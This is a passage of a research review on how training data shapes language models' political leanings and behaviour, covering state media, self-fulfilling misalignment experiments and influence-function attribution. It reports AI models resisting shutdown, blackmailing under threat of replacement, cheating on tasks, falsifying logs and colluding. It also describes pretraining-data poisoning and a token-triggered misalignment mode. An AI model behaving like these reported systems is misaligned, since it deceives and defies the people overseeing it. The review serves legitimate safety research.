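Feng and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, since news covers economics and forum users prefer to argue about social issues. Style could also contribute. Forum users state their opinions in the first person, while reporters usually attribute opinions to other people, so "I agree with this statement" looks more like a forum post. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that training on edited news affects a model's political leanings.

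Enlarging the collections and training RoBERTa for more passes had limited further effect, and its scores stayed well short of the extremes. Raising a source's share may therefore stop changing a model's worldview at some point, at least in a model this small and on this test.

The training text also affected how versions of RoBERTa detected hate speech and false claims in a study by Feng and colleagues. Versions trained on left-wing text were generally better at recognising hate speech against black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-wing text tended to do better when the targets were white people. In detecting false claims, models trained on one side's text were stricter with the other side's media. Overall accuracy differed by only a few points, so a developer who looked only at the average could easily have missed these differences.

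Before any extra training, models in the BERT family scored as more socially conservative than GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest that BERT's reliance on BookCorpus may be responsible, since modern web text tends to be more liberal than older books. This is a weak argument for an effect of books because BookCorpus consists largely of recent self-published fiction, the two families differ in design, and the team had to question them in different ways.

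### State media in web text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer better-controlled evidence about a single institutional source in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from an app that promotes official material. They searched for wording from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus based on Common Crawl.

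About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and around 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the search term. For a question about a party congress, the share among these documents matters more than the overall share. Similarly, a library collection that makes up 2% of a corpus might supply most of what the model reads about canon law or Victorian drainage, but very little of what it reads about marriage.

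Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other websites, where people had copied or quoted the official wording. A developer who sorted pages by web address would have labelled most of this text as ordinary web writing. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the paper, told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". In this corpus, copying had already separated much of the official wording from its source before training began.

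To test the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news, also from state-controlled outlets, with similar topics, dates and lengths, and a third on general Chinese web text that excluded both kinds of news. All versions then had the same post-training in English. The team asked them 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

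After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where no change would give 50%. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the difference could be large. For example, when asked "Is China an autocracy?", the model trained on web text answered that China is an autocratic state, the one trained on unscripted news denied this and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

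The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is unusually informative about provenance because the two were similar in language, period, genre and subject. The government's authorship is therefore a plausible cause of the remaining difference, but so is repetition. Many newspapers printed versions of the same script, so the scripted collection probably contained more near-copies, and the model may have learned its phrases faster as a result. Waight and colleagues expect consistent wording to strengthen an institution's influence.

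The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary pretraining. This model had been trained on relatively little other Chinese text, and the articles came late in its training. Waight and colleagues point out that later text tends to influence a model more, because new adjustments overwrite older ones. Their experiment is therefore a better guide to midtraining than to the effect of a small source scattered through trillions of tokens. They repeated it with Llama 3.1, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

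They also looked for signs of the effect in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, translated so that they couldn't tell which was which. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8% for other questions. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the national language where the press was less free. These results fit the account, but they could also arise because independent writers in a language think better of their country than foreigners do, or because developers post-train a model differently in each language.

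### Why institutional origin doesn't fix the direction

State media are institutional text, since professional staff write and edit them and an organisation decides what to publish. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million articles from state-funded or state-run outlets in the FineWeb corpora. The outlets range from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC to ones under state control such as Russia's RT. Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposite positions on Crimea, so adding Russian articles to a training mix should push a model in the opposite direction from adding Ukrainian ones. A developer who knows only that a text is edited and comes from an established institution can't predict which way it will move a model.

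A research library collects books that disagree with each other, while scripted state news repeats one message. If state media is effective because it is consistent, a broad library collection should shift a model's values less in any single direction than the same amount of scripted news. That seems likely, though no experiment has compared the two. Authors who disagree about most things can still share an assumption, as Talkie's answers about race suggest, and a varied collection won't cancel it out.

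Crawling permissions can also change a source's share of the training mix. Li, Haider and colleagues found that controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English FineWeb in 2013 and 93% in 2025. They applied 2025 labels to every year; with 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. Much of the late rise happened because independent outlets disallowed crawling while most controlled outlets still allowed it. Licensing could therefore plausibly change a model's worldview, since a developer who paid for independent journalism could restore some of what the crawl had lost. The effect in English might be small, because state media of every kind made up only 0.19% of pages in 2025.

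State media's shares are far larger in smaller languages. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual corpus, with more than half of that share coming from controlled outlets, and 6.8% of the Māori pages, all from independent outlets. A single broadcaster's decisions could noticeably affect what a model learns in either language.

Some developers already judge institutions by their aims. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text. They were worried about official outlets and about a network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data. The threat is realistic, because Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that text planted by outsiders on ordinary websites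 can survive crawling and filtering and can shift the preferences of small models. Later instruction training weakened the effect, more so in the larger models they tested.

Scanned archives have an advantage here because nobody can add a paragraph to a newspaper printed in 1925. But a developer who upweights that newspaper also upweights whatever its owner wanted readers to believe.

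## The effect of text about AI systems

Training on a newspaper archive can change how a model writes about governments or married women. Text about AI may affect a model's behaviour more directly, because developers later tell the model that it is an AI. Recent web pages contain a lot of this text and old library collections contain almost none, so web-trained and library-trained models could differ for reasons unrelated to what librarians or editors chose.

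### Self-fulfilling misalignment

In a March 2025 post, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis that models may become misaligned by learning from text about misaligned AIs, which he called self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what developers and users want, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. If a base model has been trained on hundreds of stories in which AIs resist being switched off, it may predict the same outcome when a prompt describes an AI system that discovers its owners plan to shut it down. Post-training then casts the model itself as an AI assistant, and it may behave as it has learned that AIs behave. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner calling the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical".

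It isn't clear whether ordinary text about AI should push a model toward good or bad behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that chatbots' actual behaviour in training text is overwhelmingly good. However, experts tend to write about how easily users can jailbreak chatbots (trick them into breaking their rules), and discussions of future superintelligent systems focus on misalignment. A model might therefore be more likely to expect to behave well if it identifies with today's chatbots than if it identifies with a superintelligence.

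### Four models with different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, the filtered web corpus, and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text.

The baseline model used this text unfiltered. For the second model, the team used a blocklist to remove most text about AI and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The last two models used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

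Language models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the synthetic documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. In many of the positive ones, an AI considers a misaligned action and decides against it.

To measure behaviour, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published work about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it faithful to the model's goals. They asked every question in eight formats, with the two options in both orders.

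The synthetic documents described scenarios similar to those in the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new scenarios.

The team also trained versions with the synthetic documents added only late in training, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. These versions were trained on about a tenth as much synthetic text as the models that received it throughout. All the models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

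The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last column, the team told the post-trained models that they were helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants.

| Text about AI | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
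| Misaligned AIs added in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Misaligned AIs added at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Aligned AIs added in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Aligned AIs added at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but adding text about well-behaved AIs reduced them far more. With both changes, the base model made misaligned choices 4% of the time on each set of questions. After post-training, the rate was 7% with both changes and 9% with only the added text, so removing text about AI made little further difference.

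The best evidence that text about misaligned AIs makes models less aligned comes from a model that was trained on such text only in midtraining. It had the same pretraining as the baseline, and its midtraining differed by about half a billion synthetic tokens. That small difference raised misaligned choices from 45% to 67% on the article questions and from 40% to 60% on the textbook questions. Adding ten times as much of this text throughout training raised misaligned choices by only six points over the baseline on the article questions and didn't change them on the textbook questions.

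After post-training, the model that had seen text about misaligned AIs throughout unexpectedly ended up at 21%, well below the baseline's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made bad behaviour easier to correct later, as in the experiment that added 4chan posts to a training mix. Their late-exposed models stayed above the baseline, so this explanation would hold only if timing mattered too. But the early-exposed model's misaligned choices had already fallen sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed, and the team could not explain why. They trained each model only once, so the 21% may be peculiar to that run.

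Adding aligned text modestly lowered the models' average score on seven capability tests, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model that received this text throughout had a larger drop in reasoning about everyday physical tasks, from 66% to 55%. The text also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. All four main models became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

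### Weak points in the experiment

Each question has two options and appears in both orders, so a model that guesses or always picks the first option would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time. The baseline's 45% may therefore mostly reflect uncertainty rather than a tendency to scheme learned from ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues also report that the baseline had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which would pull its score towards 50%. Part of the apparent benefit of filtering could come from the filtered model having a weaker position bias. This bias can't explain scores of 67% or 74%, or scores close to zero.

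The questions are also easy for a model that knows which answers the researcher wants. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time under an ordinary helpful instruction and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the labels are right. But a model trained on thousands of synthetic articles could learn which answer a good AI is supposed to give and still behave differently when it has a real task and a reason to cheat. The textbook questions only partly address this, because the same model wrote them in the same format and on the same subjects.

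A model can score well without the synthetic documents. OLMo-2 7B, which is similar in size and was trained without them, made misaligned choices on 8% of the article questions under the same instruction. The older Llama 2 7B did so on 19%. These models differ from Tice and colleagues' in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap, but a developer whose ordinary training already works well may gain less from synthetic documents than the fall from 34% to 9% suggests.

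Another problem with the filtering result, which matters for any comparison with library text, is that the blocklist removed many harmless pages. The team accepted this in order to miss as few bad portrayals of AI as possible. The blocklist removed any page containing a term such as "large language models" or "OpenAI". It also removed any page that mentioned a robot or similar entity together with a word from a list of negative terms, which included "dangerous" but also "goals", so it could remove a harmless report on a robot football match. One page it did remove was a news item about a public discussion of military ethics, which described a robot that looks for land mines.

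Much of the rest concerned science, software, biology and government. The filtered model's training data therefore differed from the baseline's in general subject matter, not only in the number of stories about bad AI. The filter also removed most examples of AI behaving well. On a personality test, the filtered base model scored higher than the baseline on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and its answers were closer to chance. Tice and colleagues think the model had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

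### OpenAI's follow-up

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a stronger model. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues started with a model about the size of o4-mini that had gone through standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, around 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned documents. They omitted this stage for a third copy.

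All three copies then went through post-training for reasoning, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. The team left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The finished models had similar general ability.

On the original two-option questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best, the untreated model came second, and the model trained on misaligned documents did worst, as the hypothesis predicts. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than Tice and colleagues' models did.

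The effect mostly did not carry over to seven tests of chat behaviour, including compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use, and a scenario in which a model threatened with replacement could blackmail someone. The model trained on aligned documents and the model trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The first did better on the blackmail test, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult decisions. Both did at least as well as the untreated model on every test.

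The third group of tests gave models tasks, some of which let them break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming problems. The model trained on aligned documents did best on two tests, which concerned collusion with other agents and falsified logs, but worst on one that involved checking long documents. The three models' average results across all the tasks did not differ significantly.

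The misaligned documents often improved results on these tests, which is evidence that models do not simply imitate the AIs in their training text. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document makes the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, which may then learn good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. The documents might also make a model better at noticing that it is being tested, which would raise its scores without improving its conduct elsewhere.

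This negative result is limited because each condition had only one run, the documents came late in training, and 340 million tokens may have been too few for a model of this kind. It does show that success on the two-option questions is a poor predictor of behaviour in ordinary conversations and tasks, at least for these documents. Three months later, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reported broad improvements in behaviour from a different method, rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios.

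### Comments in the assistant's own voice

The synthetic documents in these two studies mostly describe AIs from outside. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, instead had the future assistant comment on its own training text. They used a classifier to find harmful documents in 500 billion tokens from the mix developed for Olmo 3. They selected all of these documents and an equal quantity of harmless text, together about 10% of the documents.

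Another language model then wrote a short reflection for each selected document and inserted it at a random point. In each reflection, the model judged the preceding text in the first person against a constitution, a written list of values for the assistant. A marker showed where the assistant began to speak. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and together added only 0.55% to the training text.

The team trained three models with reflections: one from the start, one only in midtraining, and one with both. For comparison, it trained an ordinary model and another that learned nothing from the harmful documents. Each model had three billion parameters. The team post-trained all five on 300,000 conversations that it had rewritten in the same reflective style.

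The models then faced dilemmas that their training had not targeted. In one, an AI finds faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The model trained on reflections from the start chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Filtering out the harmful documents, or adding the reflections only in midtraining, produced no such improvement. The models with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the others favoured learning and creativity.

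Several smaller experiments help explain the result. When the team replaced the reflections with plain summaries of the documents, models with 1.7 billion parameters performed about as well as the ordinary model on a test of the constitution's values, so the content of the reflections mattered, not just the extra machine-written prose. The benefit on that test also largely disappeared when the team wrote the reflections in the third person. The same happened when the model learned from the reflections but not from the documents around them, so pairing each judgement with the document it was about mattered too.

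Minder and colleagues' third-person result may apply to the content warnings that Llama wrote for old passages in Common Corpus. If it does, a detached note about a book's prejudices may influence a model less than a comment written in the voice of the assistant it will be trained to become.

The study's improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when post-training used the matching rewritten conversations, not when it used standard answers to the same prompts. Because the models were too weak to give reliable free responses, the team scored them by the probability they assigned to each of the two options. OpenAI's experience suggests that such scores may not predict behaviour in realistic tasks.

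The 18-point advantage over the ordinary model shrank to about two points in the smaller models, which were trained on 100 billion tokens. A null result from a small model trained on a library corpus might therefore not hold for a larger one.

The studies' results differ on whether adding text late in training is enough. Tice and colleagues' base models responded most strongly to documents added at the end. Their group, Geodesic Research, has moved away from full pretraining runs because midtraining "can do the job", according to *Announcing Geodesic Research*. In Minder and colleagues' study, late reflections were enough to help a model resist jailbreaks but did not change its choices in the dilemmas. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents described situations very similar to the test questions, which a model can learn quickly, whereas the reflections taught a way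 of judging all sorts of text.

### Descriptions of a model's rules and its users

Documents about AI can also influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification for their behaviour. Models then given identical further training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced misaligned behaviour when models acted as agents, whereas the documents in OpenAI's study had made no overall difference in such tasks. One plausible explanation is that the discussions of the specification gave a reason for the good behaviour in the later examples, so the two stages reinforced each other.

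Young reports a related experiment with Nemotron 120B, a much larger model than Tice and colleagues used. The documents stated that AIs can be misaligned in a special mode, signalled by a new token, but are otherwise aligned. The misalignment then generalised selectively. A model can evidently learn both whether and when AIs behave badly from descriptions of them.

Training text about people matters too. For *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote four sets of documents about how people use chatbots, all based on the same 1,625 scenarios. One set described most users as wanting to help others, and another described most as wanting to exploit them. The other two described legitimate self-interest and simply getting a task done. Each set included news articles, research papers, company posts, policy briefs, forum threads and podcast transcripts.

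Researchers further trained copies of Qwen3-32B, a finished chat model, each on one set of texts, and repeated the training three times. The copies trained on texts about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, against at most 2% for the others. In a game where a player sends money and hopes to get some back, these copies sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of keeping it. They sent $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so the distrust they had learned was specific to people.

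Documents about exploitative users changed the model's stated beliefs even at 1% of the training tokens. Training on Tice and colleagues' misaligned-AI documents produced a different pattern of beliefs and behaviour, which suggests general pessimism about AI does not explain the effect. As in the experiment with Chinese state media, training on the documents late probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary pretraining.

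The experiment also separates the effect of a document's form from that of its message. Every set of documents had the same genres, scenarios and approximate length, and the same language model wrote them all. A policy brief made the model more trusting or more suspicious depending on the brief's claims about people.

### What this means for library and licensed text

The largest improvements in Tice and colleagues' study came from keeping the web corpus and adding machine-written documents at about 1% of the tokens. This required no licensed or archival text, and the synthetic documents cost about $500 per billion tokens to generate. Commercial chatbots wrote much of the text to order, so it had little institutional authority. The documents improved results on the test questions because they showed an AI making the right choice in the relevant kind of situation.

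An old library corpus is like a stricter version of the filtered condition in that experiment. It lacks stories about rogue AIs, but it also lacks any account of an AI that admits a mistake or accepts being switched off. Based on the filtered model, a developer could expect some reduction in misaligned choices before post-training and a smaller reduction afterwards, from 34% to 28%. Even this comparison is too favorable to the library corpus, because the filtered model still knew about the modern world and kept some basic knowledge of AI.

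A model trained only on text from before 1931, such as Talkie, would have to infer what an artificial assistant is from that text. The closest characters might be clerks and servants, who are mostly obedient, or Frankenstein's disobedient creature. Tice and colleagues' questions would reveal little about such a model, because it might lack the concepts of a training run or a successor model.

Adding AI characters to old books doesn't look like an easy way to reduce misaligned choices. Tice and colleagues added 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten in this way, about 880 million tokens, to the midtraining of a filtered model. In their version of *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The stories reduced misaligned choices much less than documents about specific high-stakes situations did. The team suggests that this may be because much of fiction is plot and scenery,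 and because a small model may struggle to apply lessons from these stories to modern settings such as a data centre. The more successful documents also resembled the test questions more closely, so this comparison provides little evidence about the value of fiction in general.

Recent institutional text has the opposite problem. Newspapers, parliamentary inquiries, academic papers and published novels all discuss dangerous AI, often at length and for good reasons. Tice and colleagues based their questions on articles by people who study the subject seriously. Text licensed from a science-fiction publisher or a technology magazine could therefore give a model more examples of AI behaving badly than average web text does. No study found so far measures how licensed collections portray AI, or how much of any difference between licensed-text and web-text models comes from those portrayals. Adding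 the same small set of synthetic documents about AI to both corpora would show whether the addition outweighs the difference in portrayals, though it would not remove that difference.

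## Tracing a model's views back to its training documents

The experiments on filters, source shares and text about AI all changed the training text and then measured the model. Few people can afford to do that with a large model, so researchers also use training-data attribution, which works backwards from a model's answers to look for the documents that shaped them. If it worked well, it could show whether a model's view of the death penalty came mostly from newspaper editorials or from forum posts, and a developer would know which source to add or remove.

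Researchers trace a model's views to its training data by studying either the whole corpus or individual documents. In corpus-level studies, they classify the content of the documents on a subject and check whether the model's answers match it. These studies cover a lot of text but can only show a correlation. Document-level methods try to identify causes by working out how one answer would have changed if one document had been missing from the training data. At the scale of a modern model, they have to rely on rough estimates.

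### The political content of whole corpora

The broadest corpus-level study is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025). Its latest version covers Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which the team chose because their training corpora don't overlap. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus, and Pythia on the Pile.

These corpora were too large for the team to classify every document, so it drew random samples. Sampling error is a minor concern because, in an earlier version of the study that used Olmo 2's pretraining text, doubling the sample from 100,000 to 200,000 documents barely changed the share of left-leaning documents (4.1% versus 4.3%).

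Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which includes documents with no political content. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left- or right-leaning, the document counted for that side. The team checked both models on news articles that expert annotators had labelled. Each model's labels, taken alone, matched the annotators' on about 70% of articles. Each model correctly labelled only half of the left-leaning articles but around 70% of the right-leaning ones, so the method probably understates the amount of left-leaning text.

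Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining corpora. It was about 6.3 in the example conversations used to post-train Olmo 3 and about 4.5 in its pairs of better and worse answers. Political documents were a small minority throughout, at 5.4% of pretraining documents on average and 2.5% of post-training ones.

The earlier version also recorded which websites the political documents in Olmo 2's training text came from. Among the most common sites, established news outlets supplied 11% of the left-leaning pretraining documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 12% and 17%, respectively. In the midtraining mix, news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents and only 1% of the right-leaning ones. The Guardian and HuffPost were the main left-leaning sources. A developer who licensed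 more professionally edited news like this might therefore move a corpus to the left. Archives and government sites contributed too little to show whether adding more of their text would move it in either direction.

To measure positions on particular issues, Ceron and colleagues had a language model judge whether each relevant document supported or opposed a policy. They then calculated a score between −1 and 1:

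stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it. The score is (839 − 217) ÷ (839 + 217), or 0.59. The table gives scores calculated the same way from the study's counts for two of the corpora.

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
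| Liberal society (civil rights, minority protections) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | −0.49 | −0.47 |

These scores contain a fair amount of error. The team tested two language models for this job on 200 hand-labelled documents per issue. The models had an average precision of 0.77 and 0.78, so about a quarter of the labels they assigned were wrong.

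The two columns are nearly identical, and all the pretraining corpora resembled each other, with an average correlation of 0.96. RefinedWeb and the Pile, which Ceron and colleagues call the least curated, leaned the same way as Olmo 3's mixes on foreign policy and economics, but the strength of the lean differed significantly. They conclude that curation largely preserves a corpus's political direction but changes how strong the lean is on some issues.

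"Curation" in that conclusion means filtering and mixing text that comes largely from the web. The Pile includes institutional text, but most of its opinions on migration or welfare could come from its web pages. The study includes no corpus made up only of library, archive or licensed text, so its finding doesn't cover text selected by librarians or publishers.

### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

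The team then compared each corpus with the stances in the answers of the model trained on it.

| Model | Training text | Correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base model | Pretraining mix | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base model | Midtraining mix | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after example conversations | Those conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after preference training | Pairs of answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
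| Olmo 3, finished model | Pairs of answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is high, at 0.88, but it is limited evidence that models absorb the politics of their training text. Each correlation is based on only eight policy issues, so the intervals are wide, and five of the seven rows concern one model family. Pythia gave so many invalid answers that its result isn't statistically significant.

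A more serious problem is that almost any left-leaning respondent would do well on this test. A model that fully supported the four policies with positive scores in the table of stances and fully opposed the other four would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, more strongly than Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. Most of the correlation therefore arises because the corpora and the models both lean left. Because the corpora are so similar, Falcon 2 would probably match the Pile about as well as it matches its own training text.

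Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish causes. The experiments that added partisan news or Chinese state media to a model's training are better evidence that slanted text shifts a model's answers. Their corpus study does show that widely used web corpora have a consistent lean, and that a model can pick up that lean without anyone intending it.

Testing provenance this way would require corpora whose texts express conflicting views. Someone could apply the same classifiers to Common Corpus or the Harvard books, then question a model trained on that text. The categories would need care with older writing, since a Victorian reformer who wanted free trade and votes for working men would count as right-wing on economics and left-wing on most other issues.

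### Opinions on Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, covered more issues and made a sharper comparison. They took 32 questions from a survey about cases before the United States Supreme Court, such as whether states can ban in-person religious gatherings during a pandemic. They put each question to eight models 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options.

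The researchers searched five training corpora for each court case's keywords and the names of its parties. In Dolma, the corpus used to train the first Olmo models, they found between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case. Llama 3 then rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's.

Two versions of Olmo correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, both highly significant. These correlations account for only about a third to two fifths of the variation between cases. The models generally didn't correlate significantly with the opinions of the American public, Democrats or Republicans. Llama 3 70B was an exception. It correlated with Democrats at 0.48 and with its presumed training corpus at 0.53, and the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.

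These results are more convincing than a match on eight issues, partly because the court's decisions went in both political directions, so a respondent who favoured one side of every question would not score well. But the study also found significant correlations between Dolma and models that weren't trained on it, including GPT-4o, whose training text is secret. Xu and colleagues suggest that the big English web corpora have similar politics. BLOOMZ didn't correlate significantly with any of the corpora linked to it, possibly because much of its training text was in languages other than English.

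The team also kept only documents of fewer than about 4,000 words, which excluded books and many judicial opinions. They counted each remaining document equally, although a long report contains far more training tokens than a short blog post. The study therefore represents short web documents about the Supreme Court better than the court's own writing.

### How influence functions work

To find the documents that influenced a single answer, a researcher would ideally remove one document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this leave-one-out retraining and notes that it usually takes too much computation to be practical. Olmo 2's training text has 3.2 billion documents, so testing each one would take 3.2 billion training runs.

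Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a project led from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used this formula for the effect of adding one more copy of a document:

change in f ≈ −(1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the quantity of interest, usually the log-probability the model gives a certain answer, and N is the number of training sequences. L(z) is the model's prediction error on document z. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a quantity would change if each of the model's parameters went up slightly. The gradient of L(z) shows how training on the document would adjust the model, and the gradient of f shows which adjustments would make the answer more likely. If the two adjustments point in similar directions, the document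 has a positive influence on the answer.

The Hessian, H, describes how the error over the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Dividing by it accounts for how strongly the rest of the training text constrains each parameter. A document that pushes on a weakly constrained parameter can change the model more than one that pushes equally hard on a strongly constrained one.

H is a table with one row and one column for every parameter. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, which has 52 billion parameters, H would have more than 10²¹ entries. They approximated H by treating each layer of the model separately and breaking each layer's table into two much smaller ones. They also left out part of every layer. They searched only some of the training text, either by scanning about ten million passages or by first selecting passages that shared words with the question.

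The theory behind influence functions assumes that training ran until the error could fall no further, but developers almost always stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues accept that their scores describe small changes around the finished model and could miss larger reorganisations during training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the method on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that it performed poorly in most of them. One fundamental reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour.

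### Where a wish to survive came from

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to some alarming answers from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. In one, a user asked the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it declined, writing that it enjoyed living and learning.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the passage that most influenced the assistant's answer came from a science-fiction story in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, asks its crew why they can't stay. The second most influential came from a story about a man close to death in the desert. Neither passage shared much wording with the answer. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages included one about Anglican bishops in colonial America and one about an Israeli coalition government, which had only words such as "existing" and "continue" in common with the answer. When the assistant described plans to gain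 power or to make paperclips without limit, the larger model's top passages were almost all articles about the dangers of advanced AI.

The team concludes that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text at an abstract level. They regard their results as weak evidence against the alternative, that the assistant had worked out for itself that survival would serve its goals. The evidence is weak because the model could have learned to plan from a very large number of documents, in which case no single one would have stood out.

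These findings fit the idea that models learn how AIs behave from text about AIs, but they also suggest that changing the training text is not a simple remedy. A blocklist for text about AI might catch the passage about Hal but would miss the one about the man in the desert. Licensed text wouldn't necessarily help, since publishers and magazines also print stories and articles like these.

The evidence comes from only a handful of answers. The assistant had gone through post-training, but the team calculated influence on base models, so the scores don't measure what post-training contributed. Nobody retrained a model without these passages to see whether the wish to survive went away. It probably wouldn't have, because influence was spread across many passages. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence on an answer.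 Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means one extra copy of the passage would make the whole answer only about 10% more likely.

### Searching a whole corpus

Later tools can search all of a model's training text instead of a sample. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces an influence method called TrackStar and applies it to an eight-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training text. Even with the gradient for each passage compressed to about 65,000 numbers, the index took up 87 terabytes.

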